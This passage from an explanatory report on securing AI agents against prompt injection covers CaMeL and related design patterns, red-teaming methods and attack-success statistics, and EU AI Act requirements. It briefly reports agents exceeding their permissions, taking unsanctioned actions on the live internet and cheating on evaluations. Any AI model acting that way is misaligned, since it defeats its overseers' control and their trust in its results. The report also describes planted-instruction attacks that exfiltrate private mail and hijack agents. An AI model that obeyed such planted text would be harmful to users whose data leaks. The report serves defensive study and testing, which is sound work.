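2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches tags to the contents that record where they came from and who may read them. These tags are called capabilities.
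3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and marks it as derived from the email. Anything that the program later computes from the address inherits the mark.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their tags. The policy allows the message if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise the agent can ask the user for approval.

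CaMeL's tags and policies correct a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would still choose the right steps, but the document would go to the wrong person. CaMeL can stop this because it tags the address as coming from the notes.

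If the interpreter has no faults and the policies are right, CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add, remove or reorder the steps of the plan, or get a value past a policy that forbids values from that source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a corresponding result for a small programming language that can represent CaMeL's tags. In that language, changes to data marked as untrusted can't influence any value that the system treats as trusted.

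### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, found a larger drop. In its AgentDojo tests, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59, though it let a small share of the attacks through. CaMeL's low task count may partly reflect the test setup, because the researchers had to adapt its code and had little reason to tune a rival system for the best result. They also had little reason to make CaMeL look secure, so their finding that no attack succeeded is more persuasive, although AgentDojo's standard attacks aren't adaptive.

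The defence can also considerably reduce the performance of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan before it saw the screen, with branches for what the agent might find there. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, the protected agents kept at most 57 percent of leading models' unprotected performance. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 percent, perhaps because a detailed plan helps a weak model.

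Foerster and colleagues also found that a deceptive page can't add a step to the plan but can lead the agent down a branch the plan already contains, for instance by getting it to click on an advertisement that takes it to the attacker's site. They had left out CaMeL's policies, which would be hard to apply here. Policies work on explicit actions such as "send this file to Bob", whereas a click at some point on the screen might log in, delete data or do nothing.

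CaMeL leaves several other problems open:

- False content. The quarantined model can still produce a misleading summary of a hostile email, and the user may believe it.
- Instructions that arrive as data. If a user says "do what Anna asks in her message", the steps have to come from the message, which the planner isn't allowed to read.
- The trusted request. Users sometimes paste in text that an attacker wrote. *PACE* (2026) describes applications in which attackers can write descriptions that reach the planner itself.
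- Policies. Somebody has to write and maintain them, and policies that ask for approval too often train users to click "yes".

Researchers have since addressed some of these limits. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, while the agent is running. It may therefore do most of a long task before reaching a step that a policy forbids, and it has no natural way to require that something happens later. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a map of all its possible paths and tests each rule against the map. One rule for an agent that makes payments reads:

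AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. If some path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

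Other systems make different compromises. FIDES plans one step at a time and hides tool outputs from the planner. RTBAS prompts the user whenever its automatic checks can't determine whether an action is safe.

Combining such controls can still leave gaps between them. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of software that tracks where data came from, but a later component discards that record before any policy can use it. A policy on tool calls also would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the data left through the display program.

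### Six design patterns

Many applications need something simpler than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and others, describes six ways to build an agent, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
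|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | At most trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content that the tools handle |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
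| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence which permitted query runs |

These patterns work best when developers know in advance what the agent will have to do. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database normally uses its first results to decide whether it needs another query, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. The action-selector pattern is the most secure of the six, but it gives up most of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

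A short list of permitted tools can also seem safer than it is. Beurer-Kellner and others describe a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. An attacker could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they recommend specialised ones. This recommendation is hard to follow for the many companies that buy an agent because they can't list its tasks beforehand, but their need for a general agent doesn't make it any safer.

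### Three dangerous capabilities and the Rule of Two

Willison offers a test that needs no new architecture. An agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it.

Willison reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that when a user asked the email assistant Superhuman to summarise recent mail, a planted email could make it submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form, including financial, legal and medical information. The data could get out because the application was allowed to load images from a Google address that also accepts form entries. Superhuman issued a fix. Most suppliers in Willison's collection of similar cases fixed the problem by blocking the route by which data left, which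 is usually easier than making the model resist the planted instruction.

Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, objects that banning agents from combining private data, untrusted content and external communication rules out more uses than people realise. A customer service agent needs all three because it has to read messages from strangers, look up customers' records and reply. The ban also addresses only data theft. An agent with no access to private data might still delete files or place orders on an attacker's behalf.

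Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers those cases. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changes state" covers actions such as editing a file or making a purchase. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person who approves its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

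A diagram that accompanies the rule labels every pair of properties "safe", which overstates the protection. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and sends messages, but can't open any private files, could still send customers an attacker's bank details. The rule's stated aim is narrower, to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. The rule also applies only within a single session, so it may not protect against a planted memory, like the travel assistant's, that takes effect in a later one.

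### A fixed plan for the email assistant

Suppose the company rebuilds its email assistant with the plan-then-execute pattern. An employee selects a stranger's message and asks for a reply. Before the assistant reads the message, it commits to four steps: read the message, search the company's documents, write a reply, and send it to the address the message came from. The stranger's text can no longer make the assistant delete mail or forward the inbox.

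The attacker can still obtain the price list. The plan permits the assistant to search for a document, attach it and reply, and the message influences what the assistant searches for. An ordinary access check would not flag this, because the employee's own password also opens the price list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there.

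The company therefore has to restrict the search tool to a folder of documents approved for customers whenever a reply goes outside the company. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so nothing in the stranger's message can change it.

The assistant loses several functions as a result. It can't answer a customer from older mail or internal files, for instance to confirm a discount a colleague agreed last week. It can't carry out instructions contained in a message, even when the employee wants it to. If a customer proposes a meeting, it can't check the calendar unless the plan already included that step. The employee can still read the message and make each request herself, but that takes time.

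The assistant can still summarise the state of a project for the employee, or tell her regular collaborators about her holiday. Beurer-Kellner and others judge that a fixed plan makes this kind of assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice of actions seldom depends on what an email says. That seems right for an assistant that drafts replies on request, but too optimistic for one that is supposed to clear an inbox by itself.

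### Approval has to come before the action

When a design can't rule out a harmful action, developers often have the agent ask a person before taking it. A warning that appears after the agent has sent a file comes too late to prevent a leak.

Manus, a general-purpose agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, had a tool that could expose its internal programming server to the internet without a person's approval. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a researcher demonstrated that planted text could make Manus use this tool and give the attacker the server's address and password. Manus can also start work when an email arrives, according to Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*, so there may be nobody at the screen to read a warning in time.

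xAI's chatbot Grok had a similar problem in August 2026. The Hacker News' *New Cryptographic Context Injection Attack* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a summary of a web page and Grok sent her name, approximate location and prompts to an outside server. The security company behind the demonstration said that Grok showed neither a request for confirmation nor a warning. No fix existed when it published its findings.

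Even a well-timed request for approval depends on the person who receives it. Tired or overloaded employees approve things they shouldn't, and checking a long email is harder over a voice interface than on a screen. An attacker may also hide data in a reply in a form the employee can't see. Exempting internal messages from approval is risky even though they stay within the company, because an attacker could use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

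### Why remedies for hallucination don't stop an attack

Companies reduce hallucination by requiring the model to cite its sources, letting it decline to answer, and having people check its facts. All three address whether a statement has support. The table applies them, along with the limit on files from the redesign above, to the email assistant's failures.

| Remedy | A refund rule the model made up | A refund rule an outsider planted | The price list sent to a stranger |
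|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Show that no source supports the rule | Point to the planted document | No effect |
| Abstention | The model may decline to answer | The model has a source, so it probably answers | No effect, since no fact is in doubt |
| Fact-checking by a person | Finds the error | Finds the error only if the checker uses a record the outsider couldn't change | Finds no error |
| Limit on which files the assistant can use | Little effect | Stops the rule if outsiders can't write to those files | Stops the leak |

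Citing sources does not protect a model against a planted document, because the model can cite that document accurately. The citation does help investigators afterwards by showing them which document to remove. Having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers differ also fails, because it will probably find the same false rule in the planted document both times.

Fact-checking can catch an attack that makes the application contradict an independent record, such as a candidate's CV. A reviewer would need the company's access rules, rather than its price records, to catch the price list leak.

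## How can a tester show that a system resists attack?

Suppose a company checks the email assistant's replies to 1,000 randomly chosen customer messages and finds factual errors in 30. The measured error rate is 3 percent, and the true rate probably lies between about 2 and 4 percent. The company can rely on this estimate next month, because its customers will ask much the same questions and won't have changed them in response to the test.

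A random sample of messages cannot represent attackers, because attackers change their messages when an attempt fails. A fixed set of test attacks also becomes less useful with repeated use, since developers can train a model on it and raise the score without making the model safer against other attacks. A security test therefore needs an opponent who chooses attacks and adapts them, and the result applies only to opponents of that kind.

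### What a sound test states

Anyone who reads the result needs to know who the opponent was, what they attacked and how the tester judged success.

| What to state | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Obtain the confidential price list |
| Access | Can email the company, but has no account there |
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its defences, but not the names of internal files |
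| Attempts | Up to 200 messages, each written after seeing how the last one fared |
| System | The version in use, with its tools, filters and an ordinary employee's permissions |
| Success | The mail server's log shows the price list going to an outside address |

Attackers often find out how a defence works, so testers shouldn't count on secrecy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, assume an attacker who knows the agent's design and defences and can query it repeatedly. People who entered Gray Swan's public contest knew even more, because they saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action the agent had to take (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

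Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message. That seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same access might do better. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, also give their attacker generous access, but they state that their figures are neither an estimate of real-world risk nor an upper bound on what other attackers could achieve.

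The number of attempts matters just as much. In the contest, 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but entrants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35 percent) at least once. A supplier could honestly advertise the 0.5 percent figure.

The criteria for success can also halve a result. In most contest scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if ordinary code found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer concealed this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16 percent of the time, but its attack success rate was 8.5 percent because many of those attacks failed the concealment check. A company gains little from learning that its price list has already gone to a stranger, so it should look at the 16 percent figure.

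An agent can pass any of these tests by refusing to work, so He and colleagues also measure how many of the user's tasks an agent completes, with and without an attack. In one of their tests, the PromptGuard filter cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 46 percent to 0.24 percent. But the agent completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks with the filter, compared with 32 percent without it, because the application discarded every document that the filter flagged.

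### Fixed attacks, automated search, people and penetration tests

The easiest test to run replays a fixed collection of attacks. A company can run it overnight after each model update to see whether an old weakness has returned. But a good score may only mean that the attacks are familiar. A study by He and colleagues compared two hardened versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, one trained with an existing method called SecOPD and the other with the researchers' own method. Fixed attacks from *AgentDojo* succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time against each version. An automated attacker that revised its messages after each failure succeeded on 30 percent of 40 selected tasks against the SecOPD version and 5 percent against the other. The researchers had picked tasks they knew to be vulnerable, so the 30 percent isn't comparable with the 0.5 percent. Still, a buyer who saw only the fixed-attack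 results would have rated the two versions about equally secure.

Chance also affects whether an attack works when it is repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the contest, and many failed against the same model, so a tester who tries each attack only once will miss some that work.

In an automated search, one language model writes an attack and the tester runs the agent on it. Another model scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal, and the attacking model uses that score to write its next attempt. The result depends on how good the attacking model is. He et al. used an attacking model with only 4 billion parameters and allowed about 250 attempts per task, and they acknowledge that a larger budget might lead to more successful attacks. An attacker may also work better against some targets than others. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade,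 against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when comparing Shade's results across models.

Automated searches also tend to keep using what has already worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with a testing system called ASPIRE, in which a search that only refined promising attacks had a success rate of 45.5 percent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only looked for new attacks had a success rate of 40.0 percent but found 81. A developer who wants to repair a system would learn more from the second search.

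Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a tool that tries each of the 132 ways to construct an injection in a published list, then reworks the ones that fail. The list groups them into 34 techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with more than 90 percent of the techniques, while no rival tool exceeded 65 percent. AutoPI has an advantage because it takes its attacks from the same list that defines the score, so the researchers also compared the attacks' variety without using the list. Tools of this kind do not test techniques that are missing from the list.

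People can invent such techniques. In Gray Swan's contest, one entrant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Without that entrant, the models might have looked considerably safer. A human red team's result therefore depends on who takes part, and a company can't reassemble the same people after every update.

Penetration testers look for flaws in the surrounding software, such as missing permission checks or a display program that contacts outside addresses. They need to work with the testers who attack the model. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first considered some of the software flaws useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. The researchers combined these flaws with a known way of hijacking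 agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. A team that tested only the model or only the software would probably have missed this attack.

### How the American and British institutes test agents

CAISI had already worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on a method for testing whether agents resist injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes how CAISI staff started from AgentDojo, fixed faults in some of its scenarios and added more serious goals for the attacker. These included running a program from an untrusted address, copying out all of a user's cloud files, and sending a phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

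The target was an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from the two institutes then developed new attacks using a random selection of the tasks in one of AgentDojo's four environments, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's set-up. The model is now old, but holding back tasks is still a good way to check that an attack doesn't depend on the examples used to develop it.

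CAISI also repeated attacks, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25.

In 2026, both institutes took part in the research on Gray Swan's contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. For example, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have beaten the most resistant models. An attacker can do the same, and can develop attacks on a model that the victim doesn't use.

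Tests with working tools can do harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of agents' hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Tests of resistance to injection also need precautions if they give an agent real mail and web access. It is safer to use dummy accounts and block all other connections.

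Scores from such tests can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers should therefore read a sample of what the agent did, including runs that the software marked as safe.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 attacks on the email assistant and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

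(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

If all n attacks in a large test fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A run of 300 failed attacks therefore gives a bound of about 1 percent. Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound because, if the true rate were above 1 percent, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 failed attacks in a row, and 0.01 percent takes 30,000.

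The trials have to be independent. If the 300 attacks are ten methods, each in 30 wordings that succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26 percent.

Even a large sample can give too narrow an interval if the attempts aren't independent. For contest scenarios in which agents used text-based tools, Dziemian and colleagues report an attack success rate of 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. Roughly 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow, but entrants reused attacks that worked, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates. They also warn that effort varied between models, so the rates don't measure the security of a real deployment.

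The 3/n bound also requires that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. A new attacker breaks this condition by trying something the tester didn't. In CAISI's experiment, changing only the attacks raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent. Replaying the old attack 30,000 times would have made the 11 percent estimate very precise, but no better at predicting the success of new attacks.

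Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a system is as strong as its resistance to the most effective technique:

lowest resistance among tested techniques ≥ lowest resistance among all techniques

The tester and the attacker are equal only if the tester happened to include the technique the system is weakest against. Even an adaptive search can miss it. In one test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

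Reviewing the code can support a much stronger claim. If the assistant's mail tool refuses any attachment from outside the approved folder, a reviewer can read the code and confirm that no output from the model can bypass that limit. This conclusion covers every possible attack on the limit, so it holds regardless of the attacker's skill or the number of emails sent.

The reviewer must still assume that the code works as written, that nobody has put the price list in the approved folder, and that data can't leave by another route, such as the display program in EchoLeak. A guarantee may also cover less than the test measures. When He and colleagues ran fixed AgentDojo attacks against CaMeL with Qwen3-4B, between 1 and 3 percent succeeded. CaMeL's guarantee covers only its plan and policies, whereas AgentDojo counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's task gets done, which may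 explain these cases. Tests therefore remain useful after a proof, mainly for finding routes that the proof left out.

### Many attacks, few methods

He and colleagues asked whether an agent becomes safer when developers train it on attacks from a more successful red team. They used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained with rewards for successful attacks. They ran each tool against Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 percent.

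The researchers then trained each model on each collection of successful attacks, either by having it imitate its own behavior when there is no attack or by rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they tested the models against three unfamiliar attacks, two of them adaptive, on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke. The table includes PIPETTE-Red, the researchers' own attack tool.

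| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected against Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Attacks collected against Llama | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama, trained with rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama, trained by imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

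In three of four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Only the gap between 19 and 11 is large. The others are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The study compares agents trained on different collections, so it doesn't show that training made any agent easier to hijack than it was before.

He et al. think the cause is repetition. Rewarding a tool for successful attacks does little to make it search for a second method once it has one that works. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so a tool can satisfy them by rewording the same attack. An agent trained on the resulting attacks may learn to resist a few methods very well but remain vulnerable to the rest.

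Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, covered the study for Help Net Security under a headline that ends "thousands of times". He and colleagues did not count repeats, so nobody knows how many of PISmith's 7,132 attacks were the same attack in new words. They estimated repetition indirectly, in four steps:

1. A language model read each successful attack and described how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
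2. Software turned the descriptions into lists of numbers and looked for 32 building blocks that could reproduce them in combination.
3. Another language model rated how fully the most relevant building blocks explained attacks from a separate published collection, ChatInject. The researchers converted its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They repeated this at nine points as each tool's collection grew.

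The second step minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the descriptions, D the building blocks, and Γ the amount of each block in each description. The first term grows when the blocks reproduce the descriptions badly. The second grows when a description uses many blocks, and α sets the weight of this second term.

A tool's score should rise if it keeps finding new methods. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two points. PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar method, reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama.

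These scores are weaker evidence than a count would be. Nobody has checked the model's ratings against human judgement. The scores also measure overlap with ChatInject, so a tool that found many methods absent from ChatInject would still score low. He and colleagues say only that poor coverage is a likely cause.

PIPETTE-Red gathered the most attacks and produced the most resistant agents, which suggests that a large collection isn't harmful in itself. Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct test of repetition, in which other researchers added automatically generated attacks to an agent's training. Those attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. A buyer whose supplier mentions thousands of successful test attacks should ask how many different methods they represent.

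### Setting an acceptable rate

CAISI publishes attack success rates without a pass mark, and it would be hard to set one that suited every application. A model supplier doesn't know which mailboxes a customer's assistant can open, and a tester can measure the rate but doesn't bear the loss. Whoever answers for the harm in the deploying company should decide what rate is acceptable, and should do so before the test so that a disappointing result can't influence the decision. The company's customers usually have no say, even when their data is at risk, which is a good reason for the law to set a minimum standard.

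A single success rate for all attacks would be a poor criterion. CAISI tested five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that file theft had a low success rate but warned against dismissing the risk, because the damage would be so much greater. The company should therefore set a separate maximum success rate for each kind of harm.

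An organization may reasonably accept factual errors in 1 percent of replies, since most do little harm and staff can correct them. A 1 percent success rate for attacks may be unacceptable, because attackers aim for the most valuable result. Dziemian and colleagues add that even a low success rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside messages a day.

Suppose the company could tolerate one leak of its price list in ten years and expects 1,000 attempts a year. It could then accept one success in 10,000 attempts, or 0.01 percent. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need to run 30,000 independent attacks without a success to support this figure, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. If attackers made ten times as many attempts as expected, the same success rate would lead to an average of one leak a year.

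Few companies could run such a test, and its result would not justify much confidence that the system would resist a new attacker. For a leak this serious, the system should pass only if ordinary code prevents the assistant from sending the file, and the testers should spend their time looking for a way around that code. A measured success rate is adequate for harms the company can detect and reverse, such as a message filed in the wrong folder.

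## Do laws and standards treat security separately from accuracy?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate accuracy and security requirements for makers of high-risk systems. American guidance separates the two similarly, but it is voluntary. None of these texts sets a maximum error rate or attack success rate, so companies still have to work out how much security is enough.

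### What Article 15 requires

The duties are in Article 15 of the Act. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. It then deals with each property separately:

- Accuracy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.
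- Robustness. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. If it keeps learning after its release, the provider must also deal with the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs.
- Cybersecurity. The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.

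For cybersecurity, the provider must, where appropriate, take technical measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model make mistakes), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

Prompt injection isn't on this list. It probably counts anyway, because the list is not exhaustive and a candidate who hides an instruction in her CV is trying to alter the system's output. But it is not clearly an adversarial example. The email assistant that sent out the price list got every fact right, so it is debatable whether the attack caused the model to make a mistake.

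Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis, describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. The second is systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A system that screens CVs, like the one Roy and colleagues audited, would normally be in the second group. An email assistant that answers customers would normally be in neither, so Article 15 would not require anyone to prevent the price list leak.

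Providers don't have to comply yet. The duties were due to apply to the second group on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

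Systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A supplier could therefore start selling a CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. This gives the supplier a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

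### Unclear borders between the terms

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 of the EU AI Act as using "robustness" for unintentional problems and "cybersecurity" for deliberate ones. However, lawyers and machine learning researchers use these terms differently from each other, and another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, counts accidents as cyberthreats too.

| Source of the term | Coping with accidental problems | Withstanding attacks |
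|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research | Non-adversarial robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness | Technical robustness |
| EU Cybersecurity Act, 2019 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |

The ethics guidelines were a starting point for the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues found that the Commission did not move resistance to attack from robustness to cybersecurity until its first draft of the Act, in 2021. One of the Act's recitals, the non-binding introductory passages that explain the law, still includes resistance to attack under robustness.

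Under the AI Act, a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The certificate rests on a definition of cybersecurity that includes accidents, while Article 15 puts accidents under robustness. The AI Act doesn't settle whether a certificate that deals with accidental failures also helps to show robustness.

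Accuracy and robustness also overlap, because researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and disturbed test data. A provider who chooses a favourable accuracy metric can therefore also make a system look more robust. Nolte and colleagues want standards to specify how providers should choose the metric.

Article 15 refers to "unauthorised" third parties, so it applies the test of authority, which worked best for telling attacks from legitimate requests. The article works less well when an agent exceeds its permissions by itself, as OpenAI's models did when they breached Hugging Face, because no third party has altered the agent's use. The robustness paragraph might apply, but "errors, faults or inconsistencies" is an odd description of an agent that pursues its task too far.

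### A standard for each property

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards. At the request of the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. A standard becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission has approved it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the law presumes that a product that follows one meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

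The Commission asked for standards in ten areas and listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate ones. The others include risk management, human oversight and record keeping.

CEN and CENELEC gave cybersecurity its own working group, but at first they planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that this joint work began in May 2025. On 4 August 2026, DIN registered a new project for accuracy alone. This brings the standards closer to the Commission's original list, but the accuracy project started late, only 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

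### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (May 2026) is the draft standard for the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15. It sets out five steps for a provider, starting with the circumstances in which people use the system and ending with the measures that protect it. The table applies these steps to a CV screener.

| Step in the draft | Example for a CV screener |
|---|---|
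| Determine the relevant circumstances | Recruiters use it to shortlist candidates; its assets include the CVs, the hiring rules and the model |
| Identify vulnerabilities | The model receives the candidate's text and the hiring rules in one sequence |
| Identify threats | A candidate hides an instruction in her CV |
| Determine the risks | She gets an interview that a better candidate should have had; the provider estimates how likely and how serious this is |
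| Select and implement measures | Mark the candidate's text; check each decision against the CV |

The provider has to link each measure to the threat it addresses, and each threat to the vulnerability it exploits. These links help an outside reviewer notice a vulnerability that no measure addresses.

The chapter on measures follows the list in Article 15. It has a part each for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and each part has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. For poisoned training data in the CV screener, a provider might:

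1. prevent the attack by restricting who can add examples;
2. detect it by looking for CVs that get unexpected results;
3. respond by taking the screener out of use;
4. resolve the problem by removing the bad examples and training the model again;
5. control the damage by having a recruiter review every rejection.

Generative models get much less space than the five classes of attack. In the contents list, the five classes take up pages 24 to 35. A single clause on threats related to generative models, including language models, begins on page 35, and the chapter on testing begins on page 36. The clause has no separate headings for topics such as prevention and detection, which seems thin for the applications most exposed to prompt injection. However, a page count doesn't measure how strict a rule is, and the longer parts also apply to language models, since poisoned training data, for instance,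 can affect any model that learns from examples.

The testing chapter has clauses on poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red teaming. It also covers which events call for a new test, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. Readers need details such as these to interpret an attack success rate. The documentation chapter covers the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, the measures and their tests, and what the provider tells customers in the instructions for use.

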